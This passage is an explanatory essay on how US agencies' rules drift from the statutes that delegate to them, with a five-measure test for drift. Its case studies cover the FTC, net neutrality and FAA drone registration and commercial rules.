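# When Technology Rules Drift from the Statute: Testing for Drift and Designing AI Delegations

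## Why legislatures delegate, and what drift means

In most democracies, the legislature regulates technology by passing a statute, usually in general terms, and a government body then writes the detailed rules that companies and individuals must follow. In the United States, Congress passes the statutes and agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write the rules. In the European Union, the Commission fills in laws that Parliament and Council have adopted, and in Britain ministers do the same through statutory instruments. A delegation is a provision in a statute that gives an agency power to make binding rules. Drift is a gap between what the statute asked for and what the agency's rules and practice deliver.

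### From statute to rule

In the United States, a bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the President signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override the President's veto. The delegation is written into that text. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires some polluters to use the "best available control technology", and Epstein and O'Halloran point out in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that Congress left it to the EPA to decide what "best" means.

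The agency then drafts a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies work, it ordinarily has to publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invite written comments from the public, commonly for 30 to 60 days. Staff read the comments, decide whether to change the draft, and publish a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant objections. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment. For more important rules, a unit of the White House budget office reads the draft before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is, which gives the President an early say. A final rule binds people much as a statute does, and the agency can penalise those who break it.

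An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards. The Act allows this when the agency has good cause not to wait for comments. It also exempts some subjects, including military and foreign affairs, from notice and comment.

Once a rule exists, the agency usually publishes guidance, which is its own nonbinding reading of the law. Firms tend to follow it anyway, since the same agency decides whom to investigate. The agency then enforces the rule through inspections, licences, fines and settlements. It can write a strict rule and then hardly enforce it, so drift can occur in enforcement as well as in the text of the rule. The last stage is court review. Someone harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to strike it down, and someone who has waited too long for a rule can ask the court to order one, though judges apply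 quite different tests to the two kinds of claim.

### Why Congress hands the work over

Congress sometimes decides policy details itself. In 1973 it raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent and left the executive branch nothing to decide. Epstein and O'Halloran measured the share of provisions that delegated policy decisions to the executive in each of 257 important laws from the decades after the Second World War. The share varied widely with the committee that wrote the bill, and was lowest for the tax and budget committees and highest for the Armed Services Committee.

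Legislatures delegate partly because they lack knowledge. The best policy may depend on technical facts that legislators do not have, or on facts that will change after they vote. A model presented at Caltech's Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy treats the second problem as the main one. In the model, a fixed statute has different effects as the world changes, and delegation lets policy adjust without a new vote. Legislators also have limited time. Hawke, in *Binding successors*, a review of the economist Murray Horn's work on public administration, notes that hours spent refining one bill are hours that legislators cannot spend on anything else.

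Legislatures also delegate to avoid blame. After a round of military base closings in the 1970s angered members, Congress required a full environmental impact statement before any further closing, and no bases closed for about a dozen years. By the late 1980s many members wanted the savings, but nobody wanted to vote to close a particular base. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission. The commission drew up one list, which the secretary of defense had to accept or reject whole. If he accepted it, the list would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution against all of it. The commission named 86 bases for closure and 54 for realignment, and the House voted down the motion to disapprove. Congress used nearly the same procedure three more times, and Epstein and O'Halloran put the combined savings at $5.6 billion a year.

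They attribute the commission to members' interests rather than to expertise, since Congress could have set one up at any time in the previous twelve years and did so only when delegation suited its members. One member's district had a base that still held unexploded Confederate shells and would cost far too much to clean up. To protect it, that member inserted a requirement that each closing pay for itself within six years, and the base stayed open.

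### Two directions of drift, and a different thing with a similar name

An agency can drift from its statute in two ways. In overreach, it regulates more, or more strictly, than the statute allows. In shortfall, it regulates less, later or more weakly than the statute requires.

Two Supreme Court cases show one agency claiming more power than its statute granted and another claiming less. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no power over tobacco, then claimed that power, and in 2000 the Court held that Congress had not granted it. The EPA said that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases as air pollutants, and in 2007 the Court held that it did. The Court did not decide in either case whether the regulation was a good idea. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009, which suggests that the agency's earlier rule was both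 overreach and a policy that a later Congress wanted.

*Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) reviews the research and finds only mixed support for the common assumption that agencies lean towards overreach because officials want bigger budgets and wider powers. Some agencies avoid expanding into new areas because it would bring controversy or a quarrel with another agency, and some officials may prefer less work. Gersen concludes that nobody knows what the typical agency is trying to maximise. There is therefore no good reason to check for overreach alone.

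Political scientists call an agency's departure from the bargain that passed the law bureaucratic drift. Coalitional drift is a change in policy that happens because later legislators or presidents want something different from what the enacting majority wanted. When a new Congress amends the statute, that is coalitional drift and ordinary democracy. The two are harder to separate when a new Congress or president leaves the text alone and influences the agency through budgets, appointments and pressure. The agency's rules then move away from an unchanged statute, and both kinds of drift are present.

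A third use of "drift" causes confusion. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use "policy drift" for what happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules. This can occur even when an agency has followed its statute faithfully.

### Why a drifted rule is hard to pull back

Congress can pass a law against a rule it dislikes. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why this threat is weaker than it looks. The paper's diagrams have two dimensions, but the argument also holds in one.

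On a scale of regulation, 0 is none and 10 is the strictest imaginable. The House's ideal policy is 3, the Senate's is 5 and the President's is 7, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal. Policy starts at 0. All three would gain from a law at 5, since even the House, which gains least, would be 2 points from its ideal instead of 3. They enact that law and have an agency carry it out.

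Suppose the agency writes a rule at 6.5, and the House and Senate want to return to 5. The President's ideal point is 7, so the correction would move policy from half a point away to two points away. The President vetoes it, and the rule stands. A rule at 3.5 also survives, because the House, whose ideal point is 3, will not pass a bill that raises policy back to 5. Any rule between 3 and 7 has at least one defender who can block a correction.

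If the agency moves to 8, it has gone too far, because all three prefer 7 to 8 and can agree on a new law. But they cannot restore 5, because the President is 2 points from 5 and only 1 point from 8. The President will sign nothing below 6, so the new law will fall between 6 and 7. The agency would have to move to 9 before the President was indifferent between its rule and the original bargain.

An agency that writes no rule leaves policy at 0, where all three are worse off than at 5, so nobody defends the inaction. But the obvious remedy, a second statute, would only repeat an instruction the agency has already failed to follow.

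The example leaves out several ways the outcome could change. With two thirds of both chambers, Congress could override the veto and restore 5. A court might strike down the rule at 6.5 even if the President supports it. The model also assumes a single encounter, whereas agencies return to Congress for money every year, and McCubbins and colleagues accept that repeated dealings could change the result. Finally, a President who can dismiss an agency's head and issue executive orders can move policy without asking either chamber, which makes drift to 6.5 more likely than drift to 3.5.

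Their main evidence comes from air pollution. After the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the courts read the law as requiring the EPA to stop clean areas from getting dirtier. They argue that the coalition that passed the law had not expected this. Congress could not substantially undo the change, so in 1977 it rewrote the EPA's rulemaking procedures instead, requiring a fuller written record and a clearer statement of reasons. The episode fits the model, although judges rather than the EPA moved the policy, and a single history chosen and interpreted by the same scholars is weak evidence on its own.

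### Control through procedure

If correction afterwards is unreliable, legislators have reason to constrain the agency beforehand. The simplest way is to write the policy into the statute in detail, but legislators often delegate because they lack the knowledge to do that. In an earlier article, from 1987, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators instead set the procedures the agency must follow in making decisions.

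This works partly through information. An agency can act only on what it knows, so rules about who must supply the facts influence who wins. US law has required a drug company to prove a product safe before selling it, while for many chemicals the government had to prove danger. Uncertainty about harm therefore tended to keep drugs off the market and those chemicals on it. Legislators can "stack the deck" this way for the groups that backed the law, even without knowing what questions will come up later.

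Procedure also takes time and happens in public. An agency that must propose a rule, wait and answer comments cannot surprise politicians with a policy already in place. Affected groups see the proposal and complain to their representatives, so legislators need not patrol the agency themselves. Political scientists compare this kind of supervision to a fire alarm. On the line, Congress hears about the proposed move to 6.5 while policy is still at 0, before anyone has got used to the new position. It can then attach a rider to a spending bill that forbids the agency to spend money on the rule, and a President who objects has to veto the whole bill.

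The evidence that procedures steer agencies toward what the enacting coalition wanted is weaker than the theory suggests. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla 1998) studies a reform of how Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency was more responsive to the doctors who stood to lose fees than to those the reform was meant to help, the opposite of what the theory predicts for notice and comment. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means.

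Gersen raises two further doubts. First, fire alarms depend on groups that want what the legislators wanted, so if the agency and the best-organised group agree, no one raises the alarm. Second, agencies usually have some choice over whether to issue a policy as a binding rule or as guidance. An agency that chooses guidance avoids notice and comment, but it cannot enforce the guidance as law. Procedure probably does slow agencies down and expose what they do, but whether it also steers them in the intended direction seems to depend on which groups take part.

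### The price of insulation

In a commentary replying to the 1989 article in the same journal issue, Murray Horn and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that a legislative bargain can unravel in two ways, and that protecting against one weakens protection against the other. The enacting coalition worries about the agency, but it should also worry about its successors, who will hold the committee chairs and the presidency in ten years and may dislike the law.

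Every power that today's legislators have to correct the agency will pass to those successors. Legislators who fear them can insulate the agency, for example by giving commissioners fixed terms or funding it outside the yearly budget. But then neither supporters nor opponents of the law have much control over the officials. Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, later treated agency design as a search for the mix of these protections with the fewest drawbacks. Some evidence suggests that legislators think this way. Gersen cites research on US states which found that legislators used insulated boards more when they were less sure who would hold power next.

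McCubbins and colleagues expect a well-designed agency to follow the groups that its procedures favour. They also expect that if those groups change their minds, the politicians who represent them will not object to the resulting change in policy. This holds only while the same groups matter to whoever is in office.

### The case of the "runaway" commission

During the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, acted against oil companies, cereal makers, funeral homes and television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 the press and many members of Congress described it as out of control. Congress held hostile hearings, stopped the children's advertising rule and put new limits on the commission's powers.

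*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argued that the FTC had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted, until the overseers changed. Most of the disputed rulemakings had begun in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 members were criticizing the commission for being slow. *Rules Without Reason*, by Muris, a critic of the rules, counts sixteen major proceedings that the FTC opened within fifteen months of a 1975 act confirming its rulemaking power, so most of them began before the 1976 election. After that election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs had served on it the year before.

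The newcomers had different views. Weingast and Moran measured these views with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives legislators. Those ratings alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the Senate's average rating fell from 46 to 38, and the subcommittee's from 57 to 26. They also found that from 1964 to 1976 the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws, such as the Truth-in-Lending Act, when the subcommittee was more liberal. They pointed out that a committee content with its agency would also hold few hearings, so the scarcity of hearings before 1979 was not the proof of neglect that others took it to be.

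Two critics responded in letters to Regulation, the magazine that had published the article. Paul Chassy, a law professor, attributed the shift in cases to a change of chairman and a move from individual cases to general rules. Robert Katzmann, of the Brookings Institution, objected that the study almost entirely ignored the House, and that the subcommittee's turnover coincided with more effective business lobbying and declining public support for regulation. These are fair criticisms of the statistics, which cannot separate the subcommittee's influence from the other changes under way. But on the main point, Katzmann conceded that the FTC had mostly stayed within what it understood to be the will of Congress.

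The 1979 clash therefore looks more like coalitional drift than like an agency escaping congressional control. But the FTC's rules may still have strayed from the statute. Weingast and Moran warn that a committee may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole, and an agency that pleases its subcommittee can still stray far from the law that both chambers passed.

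## How to test whether a rule has drifted

A subcommittee's approval does not settle whether a rule is faithful to the statute, so someone has to compare the two. It is best to write down what the statute requires before reading the rule, because a reader who starts with the rule will usually find something in the statute to support it.

### Fixing the baseline

The operative text comes first. It includes the provisions that require, permit or forbid something, and the terms that define whom they bind. Prohibitions need a separate search because Congress may have put them in another section or a later act. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a federal appeals court struck down a drone registration rule as it applied to hobbyists, because Congress had barred new rules on model aircraft. The purposes and findings that Congress enacted as part of the law come next. They help a reader choose between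 two meanings of an operative provision but rarely impose a duty by themselves. Deadlines come last.

A good baseline need not contain numbers. Section 254 of the Communications Act requires telephone and other telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payments. The statute contains no cap or rate, but it directs the agency to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programmes. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court majority read that word as both a floor and a ceiling. If the programmes need $8 billion, raising $4 billion would be too little and $16 billion too much.

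Committee reports come last because, although they explain a bill, neither chamber votes on them and the President does not sign them. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court majority first worked out what the Administrative Procedure Act required from its text, and only then cited the House and Senate reports as confirmation. A report can support a reading of the text, but a duty that appears only in a report does not belong in the baseline.

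### Five measures

A rule can depart from the baseline in whom it covers, how strict it is, when it was issued, what legal form it takes, and whether the agency enforces it. For example, a hypothetical statute requires 800 firms to pass an outside inspection every year and orders the agency to issue binding regulations within 18 months. The agency's rule covers 250 of those firms and 50 that the statute does not cover.

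Comparing only the totals, 300 firms against 800, would show a shortfall. Matching the two lists shows that the rule reaches only 250 of the 800 firms it should (31 percent), and that 50 of the 300 firms it does reach (17 percent) lie outside the statute. The rule drifts both ways, and the errors do not cancel. They are also not equally likely to be corrected. The 50 firms have reason to sue, while the 550 that escaped will keep quiet, so any suit about them would have to come from the people the inspections protect.

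The rest of the example might look like this:

| Measure | Statute | Rule and practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 800 firms | 300 firms, 250 of them among the 800 | Drift both ways |
| Strictness | Inspection every year | Inspection every two years | Shortfall |
| Timing | Within 18 months | After 42 months | Shortfall of 24 months |
| Legal form | Binding regulations | Binding regulations | No drift |
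| Enforcement | Penalty for a missed inspection | 60 firms missed one, agency pursued 6 | Probable shortfall |

Counting firms can mislead because firms differ in size. If the 250 firms make 95 percent of the product, leaving out 550 small ones may do little harm, but the omission is still drift unless the statute lets the agency exempt small firms.

The test for legal form compares what the agency issued with what Congress ordered. If Congress told an agency to issue regulations and it published guidance instead, the agency has fallen short, even if the guidance repeats the statute exactly. An agency also errs if it publishes guidance and then treats it as binding, because that gives it a rule without notice and comment.

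Enforcement is the hardest measure of drift to interpret. Six cases in a year could mean that the agency is idle or that nearly everyone complies, so the count is of little use without an estimate of violations. Even six cases for an estimated 60 violations would be only a probable shortfall, since the agency may lack the staff to do more. US judges generally let the agency decide whether to pursue a particular violator, so each decision not to act may be lawful even if together they amount to drift.

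There is no sensible way to add the five results into one score, because the statute does not set a rate for converting months of delay into missing firms.

### Whether Congress left the point open

A mismatch is drift only if the statute settled the point. If the invented statute also covered "such related businesses as the agency finds appropriate", including the 50 extra firms might not be overreach.

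For forty years, US courts followed the 1984 *Chevron* decision when a statute was unclear. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the words differently. *Loper Bright* ended this, and judges must now decide the best reading for themselves. They may learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it, but it does not bind them. The Court did not overturn earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*.

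The best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the choice to the agency. One of the Court's examples is a law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under these statutes, the judge decides the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A definition of "substantial safety hazard" is therefore not drift just because a judge would have chosen a different one.

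Testing a rule now depends largely on telling a delegation from a mere ambiguity. Hickman and Wildermuth, in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025), propose looking at the words that grant the power rather than the words the agency is interpreting. They distinguish a specific grant, such as the nuclear one, from the general "housekeeping" power that many agencies have to make rules for running their programmes, with hybrids in between. Under their proposal, judges would review rules made under specific and hybrid grants with restraint and use their own judgement on rules that rest on the general power. Judges may sort the cases differently, but the proposal suggests that anyone testing a rule should find the exact provision the agency relied on and copy out its verb.

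An agency faces a harder test when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. Under the major questions doctrine, it needs clear authorisation from Congress, and a possible reading of vague words is not enough. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2022 to reject a plan to move the country's power plants away from coal, and in 2023 to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

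The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, lets the President "regulate" importation in an emergency. President Trump relied on it to tax imports from almost every country, at rates that reached 145 percent for most Chinese goods. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs. The majority pointed out that many statutes allow officials to "regulate" something, and that the government could not name one in which the word includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates share trading but cannot tax it. The 1977 law also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

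Only three of the six Justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no President had used the law to impose tariffs in half a century, and that statutes that delegate tariff power usually cap the rate or duration. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The principal dissent would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. So the doctrine survives, but the Court has not settled how far it applies to powers over trade and security.

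The doctrine makes overreach easier to establish when the stakes are large, but it does not help show drift when an agency declines to use a large power Congress plainly gave it.

*Consumers' Research* concerns the statute itself. Congress may not hand over its legislative power, so the courts ask whether it has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court looks for a general policy and boundaries, and expects more guidance when the power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. The challengers wanted a stricter rule for levies, requiring a fixed rate or cap. The majority replied that under such a rule, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would be valid, but a law with tight limits expressed in words would not. The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according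 to the *Harvard Law Review*'s note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

A rule that follows its statute exactly can still be struck down because the delegation was invalid, and that would not be drift. But the Court also asks whether judges and the public can tell if the agency has followed the law. If they cannot, there is no baseline for proving or refuting a charge of drift.

### Net neutrality

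The rules on broadband providers show how much it matters whether the statute is open. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes two kinds of service. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier, heavily regulated like a telephone company. An "information service" offers the capability to do things such as store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications, and is not subject to that regulation. Net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, depended on classifying broadband as a telecommunications service.

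The FCC treated internet access as an information service for almost twenty years. It switched in 2015 under President Obama, back in 2018 under President Trump, and again in 2024 under President Biden. Congress had not changed the definitions. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 order and the contrary 2018 order because both were permissible under *Chevron*.

The 2024 order went to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati. An early panel suspended it, partly because the classification was probably a major question, but the final decision, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), rested on the text. The judges consulted 1990s dictionaries for the meaning of "capability" and concluded that a provider need not store or process anything itself. It is enough that customers can retrieve a film from Netflix's servers. The judges found support in a purpose written into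 the same 1996 act, which declares a policy of keeping the internet free of federal and state regulation. They thought it strange that Congress would impose common-carrier duties on internet access in the same bill. They also relied on the FCC's own early and consistent reading.

The FCC's best answer was that this reasoning would make telephone service an information service too, since a telephone also lets a caller obtain information. The judges replied that a telephone line carries what the speaker creates, while a broadband customer reaches data already stored on a computer. The FCC pointed to voicemail and call menus, which do involve stored data. The judges' distinction seems workable, but it is hardly obvious from the definitions. In 2005, when the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's earlier classification of cable internet, Justice Scalia wrote for three dissenters that cable companies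 were plainly offering telecommunications as well.

Under the court's reading, the 2024 order overreached on coverage, one of the five measures, because it put every broadband provider into a class where none belonged. The order is easier to defend on strictness, because the FCC had waived most of the common-carrier duties, including rate regulation, as the act allows. Timing was not at issue because the statute set no date, and there was nothing to enforce because the order was suspended.

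If the statute has one best reading, the 2015 and 2018 orders cannot both have been faithful to it, but if Congress left the classification to the FCC, neither order necessarily drifted. *Chevron* let judges avoid deciding which was the case. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether net neutrality is good policy. In its notice *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), EPIC, a privacy group that had backed the rules, regretted the loss of protection for customers' data.

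Presidents now have more influence over what agencies decide. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) reports that on June 29, 2026 the Court removed almost all the limits on dismissing the heads of independent agencies, overturning a 90-year-old precedent. Fixed terms now protect those officials much less. Agencies may change their reading of a statute more often when a new president takes office, but since *Loper Bright* judges no longer have to accept each new reading.

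### What a later legislature did

Congress sometimes ratifies or rejects a rule in a later statute. It does so most clearly by writing the rule's position into the text, or by forbidding or cancelling the rule. The later statute changes the baseline for judging drift from that date, but it does not show what the earlier statute meant. The Food and Drug Administration's first tobacco rule therefore remains overreach, even though Congress later gave the agency authority over tobacco.

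A vote by only one chamber of Congress is a weaker sign of drift and should be treated with caution. On net neutrality, the Senate voted in 2018 to cancel that year's deregulation, but the House did not follow. In 2019 the House passed a bill to restore the earlier rules, but the Senate did not take it up. Neither measure became law, and we can't infer from either vote what Congress meant in 1996.

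Lawyers also argue that Congress ratifies an interpretation when it reuses words that courts have already interpreted. In the tariff case, the government pointed to a 1975 appeals decision that had upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under an older law with similar wording. Congress used that wording again two years later. The majority rejected the argument because a single, expressly limited decision from a specialised appeals court did not give the words a settled meaning that Congress could be presumed to adopt. Silence from Congress is even weaker evidence of approval, since a single defender can block a repeal.

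### Whether Congress has an intent at all

The procedure seems to assume that a legislature had a collective intent. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle disputed that assumption in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It.'" Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, but his more basic objection is that majority voting may produce no consistent preference.

Suppose three equal blocs are voting on a bill to license large firms. The first bloc would most like to license all firms, then large firms only, then have no law. The second worries about small businesses, so it prefers licensing large firms only, then no law, then licensing all firms. The third prefers no law, then licensing all firms, then large firms only, because it wants any burden to fall on everybody equally. Two of the three blocs therefore prefer the large-firm bill to no law, two prefer licensing all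 firms to licensing large firms only, and two prefer no law to licensing all firms.

If the chamber's leaders allow no amendments, the bill passes. If they allow an amendment extending it to all firms, the amendment passes and the amended bill then fails. Whether the chamber "wanted" large firms licensed therefore depends on who set the agenda. Such cycles could not arise on the 0-to-10 scale used earlier to explain vetoes, because everyone on it liked a policy less the further it lay from their ideal. The bloc that wants all firms or none licensed does not fit on that scale.

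Textualists, who hold that judges should enforce the meaning of the enacted words, accept most of this and think it supports their view. Scalia argued that judges should look for an "objectified" intent, meaning what a reasonable reader would gather from the text, rather than what legislators had in mind. On this view, applying the test does not require knowing what Congress wanted. If the words cover 800 firms, the baseline is 800, however the votes came about. This reply has some difficulty with hard cases. When the three justices in the tariff case asked what a reasonable interpreter would expect Congress to delegate, they needed a view of how Congress usually behaves, which reintroduces legislators' aims.

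Purposivists, who read a statute in light of what it was meant to achieve, answer that a group can have a purpose even when its members' motives differ. A company can intend to build a factory although one director wants the jobs and another wants the tax relief. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose teaching materials shaped this school in the 1950s, advised judges to presume that a legislature consists of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. Robert Katzmann, who criticized Weingast and Moran's work on the trade commission and later became a federal appeals judge, argued in *Judging Statutes* (2014) that judges should consult committee reports because members of Congress rely on them to learn what a bill does. In the tariff case, Justice Jackson would likewise have used the reports on the 1977 law and its predecessor.

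Katzmann's case is somewhat weaker given how Congress now works. Menashi and Epstein (2024), in *Congressional Incentives and the Administrative State*, describe lawmaking in which unelected expert staff dominate and interest groups bargain with little public participation. The spending act for 2023 carried more than 900 pages of measures unrelated to spending. Few members could have studied the reports behind all of those measures, but few could have read the text either, and textualists do not require members to have read it.

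This dispute matters little for most of the five measures. Textualists and purposivists can agree that a rule came 24 months late, or that the agency published guidance when Congress ordered regulations. The dispute matters when the statute's words allow more than one reading and someone has to decide which one serves its purpose. If an enacted purpose clause supports a finding, both schools can use the clause, though textualists will give it less weight against specific words. A finding that rests only on a committee report will persuade purposivists but not textualists, and anyone who publishes it should say so.

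## Drone rules at the Federal Aviation Administration

Arguments about legislative purpose matter least when a statute forbids something outright. In 2012 Congress imposed such a prohibition on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, and in the same act told the agency to act quickly. The FAA violated the prohibition and was late in carrying out much of the rest of the act, so the same statute provides examples of both overreach and shortfall.

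### The ban on model aircraft rules

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required a plan to integrate civilian drones into the airspace other aircraft use "as soon as practicable, but not later than September 30, 2015", according to the text the FAA reproduces. Under section 336, however, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", meaning an unmanned aircraft that someone flies for recreation and keeps in sight. Rupprecht Law, the site of a lawyer who took part in the later litigation, lists further conditions, such as following a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines and giving way to crewed aircraft. The FAA kept its power to act against anyone whose flying endangered others.

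The ban made existing practice law. Since 1981 the FAA had offered voluntary guidelines to model aircraft hobbyists, and the mandatory rules it imposed on commercial drones in 2007 did not apply to them. As small drones became popular, safety incidents increased. On December 16, 2015, the FAA published an interim final rule requiring owners of small drones, including model aircraft, to register. They had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each drone with a number. Anyone who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison.

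John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule and represented himself. Federal law has long required owners to register "aircraft" before flying them, and the FAA replied that it had merely chosen not to enforce this against hobbyists. It argued that the rule ended that leniency and so was not really a new rule about model aircraft. It also argued that registration served the 2012 Act's general aim of improving aviation safety.

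In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington and rejected both of the FAA's arguments. The FAA had never read the old duty as applying to model aircraft. The 2015 rule also did more than start enforcing that duty, because it created a new online process, a new fee and new penalties for people who had not dealt with the agency before. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might well improve safety, but held that a general aim could not override a specific ban. Congress could repeal the ban, and the court would apply it until then.

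The FAA's first argument was stronger than the short opinion suggests. Spivak and Deeks (2017), in *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations*, point to the clause that preserved enforcement against dangerous flyers, and think the FAA may sincerely have believed it was moving from selective to full enforcement. They still conclude that the court was probably right, because the change brought new requirements and penalties. Kavanaugh answered that the clause covers people who endanger the airspace, and that failing to register does not endanger it.

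Spivak and Deeks also report that the registry held 836,577 registrations at the time, 764,830 of them by hobbyists. On the coverage measure, up to 91 percent of registrations came from people whom Congress had told the FAA not to regulate. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since some hobbyists will not have met all of section 336's conditions.

Taylor lost the other half of his case. In September 2015 the FAA had also issued an advisory circular, a form it normally uses for guidance, which stated that model aircraft "must not" fly in the restricted zone around Washington without authorisation. Taylor argued that this too was a forbidden rule. But the law allows 60 days to challenge an FAA order, and Taylor, who learned of the circular only when the agency publicised it, filed more than two months after that deadline. The judges therefore never decided whether the circular broke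 section 336. A rule that has drifted from its statute can survive in court because nobody challenged it in time.

### Drift or foresight?

Congress restored the registration rule on December 12, 2017, less than seven months after the court struck it down. It did so through a paragraph in the annual defence act, which Rupprecht Law quotes, and named the court case in that paragraph. In October 2018 Congress replaced section 336 with a narrower exception, under which hobbyists must register and pass a safety test.

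The FAA may appear merely to have acted early, because circumstances had changed since 2012. Hampton (2014), of the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, told a House committee that the FAA expected about 7,500 active drones in the country within five years. By May 2017 the registry held nearly ten times that many registrations, not counting those from hobbyists. This is close to what Galvin and Hacker call policy drift, in which conditions change but the law does not, and the registration rule was in effect the agency's attempt to update the law on its own.

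But if correctly forecasting a change in the statute counted as compliance, section 336 would have protected hobbyists only for as long as the FAA expected it to last. As with the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco rule, the later statute changed the baseline only from its own date, so the registration rule was overreach until the court struck it down. The wording of the restoration supports this reading, because Congress accepted that the court had vacated the rules and brought them back from the date of the new law, without declaring that the FAA had been right about the 2012 Act.

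Although the ban lasted only six years, it meant that the FAA and its allies had to persuade both chambers and the President to allow registration, rather than hobbyists having to persuade them to stop it. After the ruling, the drone industry association AUVSI and the main helicopter association called for legislation, while the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the hobbyists' organisation, welcomed the outcome. Congress heard from each side and chose, which is roughly what delegation theory says should happen when an agency wants more power than it has.

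Rupprecht Law's main complaint about registration as a policy is that nobody checked the names and addresses, so a careless flyer could register under a false name or not at all. The act that restored registration didn't change this, because it brought back the same rules.

### Late rules for commercial drones

Commercial operators had the opposite problem, because the FAA had not written general rules under which a business could fly a small drone. The 2012 Act called for a final rule by August 2014, and the agency had missed that date when Hampton testified in December. The rule, known as Part 107, came out in June 2016, about 22 months late. Until then, companies had to request exemptions one at a time, and the FAA granted the first of them in 2014.

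The wider deadline for integration, September 30, 2015, also passed unmet. The FAA defended itself at the time by saying that integration had "to proceed on an incremental basis", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose members wanted to use drones for newsgathering. This seems to be a shortfall, since Congress can hardly have wanted a plan that nobody carried out. But the date governed what the plan had to provide for, so a strict reader might say that the FAA owed Congress only a plan with that date in it. The late small-drone rule is therefore a clearer example of a shortfall.

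Some people in the industry thought that Congress had given the agency more time. sUAS News' *It's official scrap 2015 for UAS integration in the USA* (2014) reported that it had, citing a House Appropriations Committee report. Legislators can use a committee report to signal that they will tolerate a delay, but the report cannot change a deadline that both chambers enacted.

Part 107 also left out the privacy safeguards that more than 100 experts and organisations had petitioned the FAA to write. EPIC's *Court Strikes Down FAA Registration Requirement for Hobbyist Drones* explains that the group sued over the omission, citing Congress's demand for a "comprehensive plan". The same appeals court dismissed the suit in June 2018, without ruling on that argument, because EPIC had not shown that the rule injured it or its members. Congress had ordered the *safe* integration of drones, and a duty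 to regulate surveillance has to be inferred from the word "comprehensive". On the test set out earlier, this looks more like a gap in the statute than a shortfall in the rule. The dismissal also shows how unevenly courts police the two directions of drift. Taylor had to fill in a form and pay a fee, so nobody doubted that the rule affected him, while people who might one day be filmed from the air had no such definite harm to show a judge.

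### Two clocks for flight beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 required the pilot to keep the drone in view, which severely limited deliveries, pipeline inspections and disaster relief. An operator who wanted to fly farther had to ask the FAA for a waiver. Section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 was meant to end this arrangement. DRONELIFE (2024) quotes a Senate committee aide who called the provision the "crown jewel" of the act's drone title.

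Section 930, codified in the U.S. Code as *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems*, required the FAA to publish a proposed rule within 4 months of enactment and a final rule "not later than 16 months after publishing the proposed rule". The 16-month period therefore starts only when the FAA publishes its proposal.

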